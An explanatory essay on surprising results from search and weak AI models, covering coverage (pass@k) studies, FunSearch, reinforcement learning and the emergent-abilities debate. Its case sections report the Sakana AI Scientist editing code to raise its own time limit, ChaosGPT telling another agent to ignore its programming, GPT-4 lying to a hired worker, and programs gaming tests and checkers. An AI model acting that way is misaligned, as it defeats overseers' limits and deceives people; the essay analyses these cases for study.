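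In another case, Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to predict what the video game Doom would do next, then used these predictions as a substitute for the game that took less computing power to run. Inside this substitute they trained a tiny controller to survive monsters that throw fireballs. It found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing and put out fireballs that had begun to form. The controller had found situations in which the predictions were wrong, so its trick didn't work in the real game.

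The physicist Mario Krenn got a much better surprise in 2014. He wrote a program that randomly assembled virtual optics experiments from parts available in his laboratory, such as lasers and crystals. It calculated what each setup would do to particles of light and reported any that produced a certain kind of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. It also added useful setups to its list of parts, so later attempts could build on them. Krenn gave it two crystals, each of which could make a pair of particles linked in three dimensions, and assumed it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions.

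A week later the program had found a setup with ten. After days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn realized that it had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s, which he had not known about. The setup left open which crystal the light came from, and this uncertainty supplied the extra dimension. Nobody had connected the technique to this kind of entanglement before. Krenn and his colleagues extended it to many other cases by hand. They told Dharna and colleagues that nobody on Krenn's team had invented the theoretical idea in the team's paper.

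Krenn's program used no deeper reasoning than the Doom controller. Both tried things and kept what scored well. They differed mainly in the accuracy of their simulators. Krenn's simulator had the physics right, so a result that seemed impossible turned out to be true. The simulator that stood in for Doom had errors, which the controller exploited. A surprisingly good score from a simple search is therefore a reason to check the simulator for errors before crediting the program with a clever plan.

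### Cases that shrink on inspection

ChaosGPT achieved the least of any program here, though its goals were the most ambitious. In 2023 someone took Auto-GPT, a program that has a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out, and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* identifies the language model as GPT-3.5.

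ChaosGPT began by searching the web for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb. According to Futurism, it then tried to recruit another GPT-3.5 agent, which replied that it stood for peace. ChaosGPT told the agent to ignore its programming, and when that failed, it went back to searching the web. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reported that its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

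Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* says that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to do harm, and that agents of this type struggled with long plans and repeated their mistakes. ChaosGPT also lacked most of what made the simpler programs effective. Murphy's program could test 1,600 continuations before each move and undo all of them, whereas ChaosGPT acted directly on the world and received no feedback on whether a web search had brought it closer to global dominance. One run of a 2023 model is little evidence of what a better model would do, but it does show that a system can have an alarming goal and write a plan for it without the plan being workable.

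The "AI Scientist" is a harder case. The Japanese company Sakana AI built it with academic partners in 2024 to run machine-learning research by itself, using language models to propose ideas, edit code, run experiments and write papers. Its developers gave each experiment a two-hour limit. When one experiment ran too long, the system edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script launch itself over and over until it crashed. In their account to Dharna and colleagues, the developers call these "sneaky ways" to get more running time.

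Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the episode in depth, was unimpressed. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes his explanation that the system used a coding tool that shows a language model an error message and asks for a fix. If the error is a timeout, raising the time limit is an obvious fix. The post adds that the programmers had done nothing to stop the system from changing its own code.

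Koppel's reading seems better because it explains the edit without assuming that the system was pursuing any goal beyond the next fix. It can also be tested. If he is right, the system should "fix" whatever error it sees and leave the limit alone when there is no error. If the system was seeking more computing time, it should sometimes raise the limit without being prompted. The self-launching script adds little support for the more dramatic reading, since a crash would hinder a system that was trying to get more done.

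The motive hardly matters to the person who set the limit, though, because the limit failed and would have failed the same way if it had been there for safety. The practical remedy is to enforce the limit somewhere the model cannot edit.

The AI Scientist also shows how quickly a weak system can stop being weak. In 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten, experts found its papers trivial and poorly reasoned, and an automated reviewer accepted about one in eighty. By March 2026, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Nature* that reviewers scored one of its manuscripts high enough for acceptance at a conference workshop, which has a lower standard than the main conference.

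### What case reports can and cannot prove

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. We now know that a program can win by causing a computer crash without knowing what a crash is. But we can't tell from these stories how often such things happen, because nobody counted the attempts.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on mailing lists for stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Suppose the field had carried out a million runs. If one run in 10,000 produced a good story, there would be 100 to choose from, and if one in 100 did, there would be 10,000. Either rate would produce enough stories to fill the paper, so readers couldn't tell from it which was correct.

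The stories surely exaggerate somewhat how clever simple programs are, since dull failures make bad anecdotes. But Lehman and colleagues point out that exploits often go unreported too, because researchers treat them as a nuisance, fix the test and publish only the final experiment. They think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to reward and what they actually rewarded. So the collections may overstate how often brilliant accidents happen and understate how often programs exploit bad tests.

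Details also get lost when people retell a story. In one widely repeated case, GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and claimed to have poor eyesight. Dharna and colleagues found in the testers' own report that the testers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account, and done the clicking and typing, though the lie was the model's own. Firsthand accounts are better but not neutral. Some of the people who built the AI Scientist also helped write the collection that describes its "sneaky" behavior.

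Murphy's report is more useful than most because it covers all seven games he tried, including the failures. He describes this kind of pausing in two of the games, and it led to something in only one. The sample is tiny, and he ran most of the games only a few times.

One story in the Lehman collection includes a measured success rate. Richard Lenski and colleagues let small self-copying programs evolve in many separate populations to see whether any would evolve EQU, a function that checks whether two numbers are equal. About half of the populations did, by different routes that used between 17 and 43 instructions. In two cases, a mutation halved the program's fitness before a later mutation completed the function. The researchers could calculate a rate because they chose the target beforehand and repeated the experiment.

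Similar surprises in unrelated projects are weaker evidence of the same kind. One team searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk and included a category for gaits in which no foot touches the ground. They expected that category to stay empty, but a simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Years later, another team ran a similar search with a two-legged humanoid, which fell over and slid on its hips. Both searches rewarded filling every category, so the results probably came more from the setup than from one lucky run.

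### Does a plan count if nothing represents it?

If a plan is just a sequence of steps that reaches a goal, then the program carried one out in Bubble Bobble when it paused, waited, resumed and killed three monsters. However, it never stored that plan. It did plan in a literal sense, by storing sequences of button presses and testing them before acting, but none of those sequences was longer than 800 frames, and the pause lasted about a thousand. The long pause resulted from many separate decisions not to resume yet.

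The tic-tac-toe network is an even clearer case. As far as the account goes, it only took in the board and put out a move. The researchers explained that it won because playing a distant square filled its opponent's memory, which forfeited the game, but the network itself did not represent that sequence. A system can therefore get a clever result without representing a plan. ChaosGPT, by contrast, had its goals and steps written out in plain English but achieved nothing significant.

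Whether a system represents a goal matters for predicting what it will do next, but not for judging the damage. If the opponent's board had a fixed size, a player that represented the goal of crashing its opponent might look for another way to do it. The evolved network would probably keep naming distant squares and lose.

Charles Ofria, who studied the same kind of self-copying programs as Lenski, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and sped up afterwards.

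Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. That helped, but programs evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test and then copying faster outside it. The population got around the new test much as a planner would have, although no single program had worked out how to beat it. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds down each family line and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

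## Experiments that give a weak language model many attempts

Stories about surprising programs rarely include the number of failed attempts. Researchers can easily get this number for a language model by giving it the same problem thousands of times and counting the failures.

### How researchers measure coverage

The usual measure is coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers could make exactly k attempts at each problem and see whether any succeeded, but the result would depend a lot on luck. They usually make a larger number of attempts, N, and count the successes. For each problem, they then calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the N include at least one success:

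1 − (ways to choose k of the failed attempts) ÷ (ways to choose k of all N attempts)

Suppose a model solves a problem in one of ten attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 126 of them leave out the success, so pass@5 for this problem is 50%. Coverage is the average of pass@5 over all problems. Putting the measured success rate of 10% into the many-attempts formula gives 41%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

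### From one attempt to ten thousand

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five sets of problems. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH contains harder ones. MiniF2F-MATH requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite contains a subset of the software bugs in SWE-bench.

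On the first four sets, Brown and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per problem with two of Meta's Llama 3 models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They made only 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, because each attempt there is a whole session of reading and editing code. Every attempt started from the same prompt, so the models could not learn from earlier failures.

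OpenAI's GPT-4o beat these three models on every task when each model had one attempt. With enough attempts, all three passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score. DeepSeek's model also passed the best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time, 43%.

Brown and colleagues tried smaller models, including Google's Gemma-2B and the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters), on MATH and CodeContests. The last column below gives the many-attempts formula's prediction if every problem were equally hard for the model.

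| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts | Prediction for equally hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) | over 99% |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) | about 86% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | over 99% |

The real figures are much lower than the predictions because the successes cluster on the easier problems. Gemma-2B wrote a working program about once in 5,000 attempts on average, but with 10,000 attempts at each problem, it solved only about one in 14.

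The 57% for Pythia-160M probably overstates what that model can do. An attempt at a MATH problem counts as a success if the final answer is right, and the answer is often a short number, so a model with 10,000 attempts can guess many of these answers without solving the problems. On CodeContests, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing hardly helps, no Pythia model solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code, which may well be part of the reason.

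Many attempts with a weak model can cost less than one attempt with a strong model. At 2024 prices, five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total. One attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. For the same amount of computation, the smaller Llama model had higher coverage than the larger one on the word problems and the Lean proofs, but the larger one was almost always better on CodeContests.

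### Why the gains follow a regular curve

Coverage rose smoothly with the number of attempts, usually along a curve called a power law. This is odd because the many-attempts formula predicts a different curve for any single problem. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, every extra attempt halves the chance that all of them fail, so that after ten attempts it is about one in 1,000. Under a power law, the shortfall from full coverage shrinks much more slowly, by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold.

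Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference using results for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. Each problem did follow the formula. The power law appeared only in the average, because the problems differed so much in difficulty. The models solved the easier ones early, leaving harder and harder ones.

For example, suppose a model's single-attempt success rates on a benchmark's problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1), so about 9% of the problems remain unsolved after ten attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share by a factor of about ten.

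Real benchmarks often have more problems with success rates near zero than an even spread would, so the shortfall shrinks more slowly as attempts increase. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the share of problems with success rate p varies as p^(b−1) when p is close to zero, the shortfall (strictly, the negative logarithm of coverage) after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^−b. Under mild assumptions, the reverse also holds. An even spread corresponds to b = 1. If b is 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut the shortfall only by a factor of about three.

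So the smooth curve mostly describes how hard the problems are for the model, not any improvement over repeated attempts. Researchers can also measure the spread of success rates with fewer attempts and calculate the rest of the curve. In tests on artificial data, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the coverage figures. The forecast still depends on guessing how many problems have success rates too low to measure.

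### Someone has to pick out the right answer

On MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.4% after 10,000. Someone without the answer key would have gained almost nothing from the extra attempts. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing one answer from the attempts: taking the most common answer, taking the answer rated highest by a reward model (a second model trained to rate answers), and taking a vote weighted by those ratings. The method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

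Voting can't pick out a right answer that the model rarely gives. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. A reward model could in principle recognize a rare right answer, but the one in this experiment usually didn't.

Proof checkers and software tests don't have this problem, since they can check each attempt separately. When they work well, any increase in coverage means more problems solved. But tests can be faulty. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same solution, so some solutions could pass by chance. The results were similar without those problems. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions listed as correct, in some cases because a problem had several correct outputs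 and the tests accepted only one.

### FunSearch, a fast model with an exact checker

A good checker can turn a model's rare successes into new knowledge. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) did this with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, using a language model they had chosen for speed over quality. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, they applied FunSearch to several problems, including the cap set problem.

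A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists lie on a line. The nine two-digit lists form a 3 × 3 grid, and the largest cap set in that grid has four lists. In 2023, mathematicians knew the largest size only for lists of up to six digits. For eight digits, there are far too many collections to try them all, but it is easy to check any one of them.

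The researchers wrote a short program that builds a cap set by taking lists in order of priority and skipping any that would complete a line. They left only the priority rule for the model to write, starting from a trivial rule that treats all lists alike. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two earlier rules from a database, favoring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
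2. The language model, called Codey, writes a new rule.
3. A checker runs the program with the new rule and measures the cap set it builds. FunSearch throws away rules that crash, take too long or give an invalid result.
4. The remaining rules go into the database, which consists of separate "islands" so that one early success doesn't take over. From time to time, FunSearch clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good rule from a surviving island.

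FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists of eight digits, larger than any known before. A computer can verify this by checking every set of three lists, so accepting the result doesn't require trusting the model.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that only 4 of 140 runs found the record set. A team that stopped after five runs would have had about a 13% chance of finding it. Other problems were much easier. All 15 runs on three related problems improved a bound on how fast cap sets can grow, and all ten runs on a problem about packing items into bins beat two standard methods. The better of those methods exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.9%, while the rules from FunSearch exceeded it by 0.44% on average.

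The researchers also tested which parts of the system mattered. They used a related problem in which the target was a collection of 3,003 lists. The full system reached it in two of five runs, after generating about two million programs, and they estimated that such a run cost $800 to $1,400. When they gave Codey only the original prompt each time, without feedback, it did much worse and never reached the target. Runs that replaced the language model with random code edits did worse still, and were at least 240 lists short even after more than 50 million programs.

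StarCoder, a freely available model with 15 billion parameters, also missed the target in all five runs, but it found collections large enough to beat the previous record for the bound. So the language model had to be much better than random, but not especially good. People also contributed a lot by writing the surrounding program and noticing a symmetry in one of the early results, which let them narrow the search and solve larger cases.

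### What came after FunSearch

Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole programs and needs thousands of model calls rather than the millions FunSearch needed. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most and improved on several.

AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger models, but a weak one is sometimes enough. On a fairly simple problem about functions, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. But it cost 15 to 30 times less per token, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder geometric problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that mixed in a cheap model did better than runs with only the best models, perhaps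 because the cheap model's ideas were more varied, though usually worse.

Other groups soon obtained results with simpler tools:

- *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.
- *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a similar approach to improve results on how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can contain without forming a forbidden pattern.
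- *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) broke ten records for packing circles for $28, using a single script that calls a language model once per round.
- *The Little Scientist* (2026) had a model form and test hypotheses one after another, and reached a top-ranked result on its own task with 2,100 model calls.

These searches still depend heavily on people and on the checker. In one experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve did poorly until they told it that a better construction of a certain size existed. It soon found some, without being told how to build one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes, for example when a checker tested a condition only at selected points instead of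 everywhere.

A record score does not show whether the system had a new idea. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary coding systems, each run lasting 100 rounds. In a typical run, the score jumped and then stayed flat. On some of the mathematical problems, they took a program from the middle of a run and tuned its numbers with standard software, using only 24 trials. The tuned program matched or beat the run's final best in 13 of 15 cases, so the later rounds often added little beyond what ordinary tuning could achieve. On programming contests, two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their better scores on public tests did not carry over to hidden tests.

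Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether the jackpots were luck by giving a model the original prompt ten more times for each of 36 record-setting programs. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. That seems too generous, because the prompt already contained good earlier programs. In one example, the new programs scored 96% of the original, but the paper labels the pattern "parent-revert", which suggests that the model had mostly gone back to the earlier version.

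### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Unlike repeated attempts, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems before and after this training, to find out whether it adds new abilities or only makes rare successes common.

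The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

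This can happen if training makes a model more reliable on some problems and worse on others. For example, on a test with two problems, the base model might solve one 10% of the time and the other 1%, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5.5%. With 256 attempts, the trained model's coverage rises only to 50%, while the base model's rises to about 96%.

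Yue and colleagues conclude that training does not take a model beyond what its base model can already do. On AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise coverage at every number of attempts.

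Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that many of the base model's successes are lucky, because a model given enough attempts can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. They counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is especially useful because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the answers. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on Minerva.

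Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding right answers can improve reasoning even when only the answers are checked. Suppose a model uses sound reasoning in 10% of its attempts. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, so the average success rate is 18%. Because attempts with sound reasoning succeed far more often than average, training makes them more common. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds and sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. The explanation is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, because the model already used sound reasoning in some attempts before training.

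How often are the successes lucky? The hand checks are small, and they mostly favor the base models:

- Brown and colleagues graded 105 correct answers by the smaller Llama model to GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Of the 15 from problems that the model rarely solved, 11 were sound, one was flawed and three came from a problem with a wrong answer key.
- Yue and colleagues looked at GSM8K problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. For similarly hard AIME 2024 problems, the figure was five of six, leaving out one unclear case.

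Wen and colleagues used a language model with eight billion parameters to judge most of the reasoning, which allowed far more checks but is less reliable. They had it judge each attempt several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

Lucky answers surely inflate coverage in mathematics, but they can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. The base models also caught up in programming, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible. But Wen and colleagues cite another team that found a lasting advantage for a trained model on a newer programming benchmark, so whether base models catch up may depend on the task and the training.

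Researchers have more recently looked for ways past the base model's limits. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which organizes what the model practices on, can enable it to solve problems it hadn't solved before, where standard training has no successes to reward. Wang and colleagues' training on single steps of algebra suggests another way.

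If only reliable skills count as abilities, then training that makes rare successes common creates an ability, and Yue and colleagues' results mainly concern where that ability comes from.

### When there is only one attempt

In all these experiments, the model could fail with almost no consequences. FunSearch wasted some computing time in the 136 runs that failed to find the record cap set. When DeepSeek's model made 250 attempts to fix a software fault, each attempt began with a fresh copy of the code.

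If only the first attempt counts, DeepSeek's model scores 15.9%, not 56%. Writing many plans and carrying out only the best doesn't solve this for a task like winning an election, because no checker can pick out the best plan in advance. Voting or a reward model may do little better at choosing a plan than they did at choosing answers on MATH.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's first attempt, but so far it has achieved only part of the gain that comes from repeated attempts. Yue and colleagues trained a model with six methods and compared its single-attempt score with the share of problems the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. With every method, the trained model scored more than 40 percentage points lower.

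## Test scores plotted against model size: are the jumps real or made by the measure?

Most claims about emergent abilities rest on graphs of test scores against model size, in which scores stay flat and then climb steeply. The debate over these graphs was most intense from 2022 to 2024. The models involved are now long out of date, but the reasoning applies to any model.

### The curves that started the dispute

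Wei and colleagues gathered curves for five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples before the question.

The arithmetic benchmark mixed addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers with multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3's score was close to zero at every size up to about 7 billion parameters, then jumped at 13 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, guessing gives a score of about 25%. Versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while versions with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

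In a third test, Word in Context, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. But PaLM, which had much the same design, did better than guessing once Google scaled it up to 540 billion parameters. So scores that stay flat as models grow don't show that a type of model will never learn a task.

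The largest supply of curves came from BIG-Bench, a benchmark of more than 200 tasks that 450 researchers compiled. Its creators had already noticed that some tasks showed "breakthrough" behavior. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that most tasks improved smoothly with size, but Wei and colleagues got a different picture when they sorted 210 tasks by hand:

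| Pattern as models grew | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 58 |
| Near guessing, then clearly above it | 67 |
| No model better than guessing | 45 |
| Anything else, such as noisy scores | 40 |

Of the 67 emergent tasks, 25 appeared with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. Two of the researchers labeled the tasks together and admit that "near guessing" is a matter of judgment. They found no clear trend in which kinds of task jumped. Even within arithmetic, several simple tasks improved steadily while a modified version jumped. Wei counted 137 emergent abilities across all benchmarks in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*.

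Even fairly small models can show emergence in this sense. Training LaMDA models to write out their intermediate steps helped those with at least 40 million parameters add eight-digit numbers. Factors other than size also matter. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat guessing, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

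In 2023, Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They pointed out that most of the tests gave no credit for a partly correct answer.

Suppose a model is adding numbers and the answer has five digits. If it gets each digit right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A larger model that gets each digit right 90% of the time gets the whole answer right about 59% of the time. The score per digit has risen by half, but the score for whole answers is more than seven times as high. The same compounding makes long plans fail, because every step has to go right.

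Schaeffer and colleagues expressed this mathematically, assuming that loss falls smoothly as models grow. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), and the chance of getting L tokens right in a row is e^(−L × loss). The table uses invented figures for a five-token answer, with loss halving each time the model gets ten times larger.

| Parameters | Loss | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
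|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.0006% |
| 1 billion | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.25% |
| 10 billion | 0.6 | 2.3 | 5% |
| 100 billion | 0.3 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 1 trillion | 0.15 | 0.7 | 47% |

On a graph of the last column for the five models, the ability seems to be missing up to a billion parameters and then to rise sharply. A graph of the wrong tokens for the same models shows a nearly straight line.

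A short test makes the effect stronger. The billion-parameter model answers about one in 400 questions correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it has a 78% chance of scoring zero. Someone reading the graph would conclude that it can't do the task at all.

The argument fits the actual arithmetic scores quite well. Models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition. If the answers have three digits and errors in different digits are independent, those scores correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Per-digit accuracy then rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and about 13 between the last two, so it improved somewhat more slowly over the range where the test score jumped from 8% to 80%.

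Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation because the answer is a single letter, so errors don't compound. A model gets the point only if it gives the right option a higher probability than every other option. If the right option goes from 30% to 34% while its closest rival goes from 34% to 30%, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, makes the general point that a benchmark measures how often a hidden, continuous score exceeds a cutoff, so the reported figure can change sharply even if the hidden score moves smoothly.

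Thresholds on individual questions produce a sharp jump in the average score only if models cross most of them at about the same size. If some questions are much easier than others, models will start getting them right one by one as size increases, and the average will rise gradually. Thresholds are therefore a less convincing explanation for a jump on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, than for a jump on long sums.

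### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues began with GPT-3 because the public could send it questions. They asked four sizes of the model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact answers, they saw the familiar jump on the longer answers. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

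The researchers also wrote many more test questions, which let them measure very low scores. Every model gave exact answers more often than chance, including the ones that had seemed unable to do the task.

This result suggests that at least some emergent abilities began as rare, lucky successes and became common as models grew. In the invented example above, the model with a billion parameters would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one right answer in 1,000 attempts.

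The weakness of this test is that it used only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, and a smooth curve can fit four points without showing what happens in a gap that wide.

Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench to see which metrics produced jumps. They used a score from the benchmark's creators, which divides the total change across all sizes by the median change from one size to the next. If four models improve in equal steps, the score is 3. If the models get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the score is 8.5. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-labeled list, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a point only if the model rates the correct multiple-choice option highest.

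How much the 92% shows depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If they accounted for 90% of all its results, the figure would mean almost nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in part that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, so real jumps should have shown up under the other metrics too. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti and colleagues object that Schaeffer's team counted a case as emergent only if its score exceeded 100, when they think 20 could be enough. Their own example of an obvious jump scores 8.5, so even a cutoff of 20 would miss it.

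The team also rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers. When they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce sudden jumps by changing the measure, using models that process images, where researchers had not reported such jumps. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed similar jumps when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

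The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but they can't show that this happened in any particular case with language models. The GPT-3 and LaMDA results therefore matter more.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that anyone who looks through enough graphs will find some that jump by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with roughly 40 metrics and 10 model families. Schaeffer's team put the number of combinations at about a million. Multiplying the figures gives 88,000, which is still enough for some graphs to jump by chance.

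### When only the whole answer counts

Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks, the all-or-nothing score is the one people care about. If you ask ChatGPT for 15 + 23, for example, the answer should be 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help measure whether the model can add.

Miranda, one of the Stanford researchers, disagrees about arithmetic. In an interview with AIhub, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), he says that a high-school student who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because one slip doesn't show that the student can't do math.

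Counting only fully correct answers and counting correct digits are both valid ways to score a model, but they serve different purposes. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs the first, since a bridge calculation with one wrong digit may be worse than useless. The second is more useful for predicting whether the next model will be able to do the calculation.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain over a short period. According to the post, a change of metric removes many of the jumps in test scores, but not all of them are mirages. Real tasks often consist of many steps that all have to go right, and nobody may know what the steps are until some system has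 done the task, which leaves no way to give partial credit.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable. The mirage argument shows that models were improving before their scores jumped, but that improvement is useful as a warning only if someone is measuring the right thing at the time.

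### Partial credit does not always remove the jump

In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already tested the scoring explanation by measuring LaMDA's loss on the right answers for six BIG-Bench tasks where its scores jumped. Loss fell with size even among the small models whose scores were flat, as the Stanford team's theory would later predict. But Wei points to a large bend in the loss curve itself on one task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

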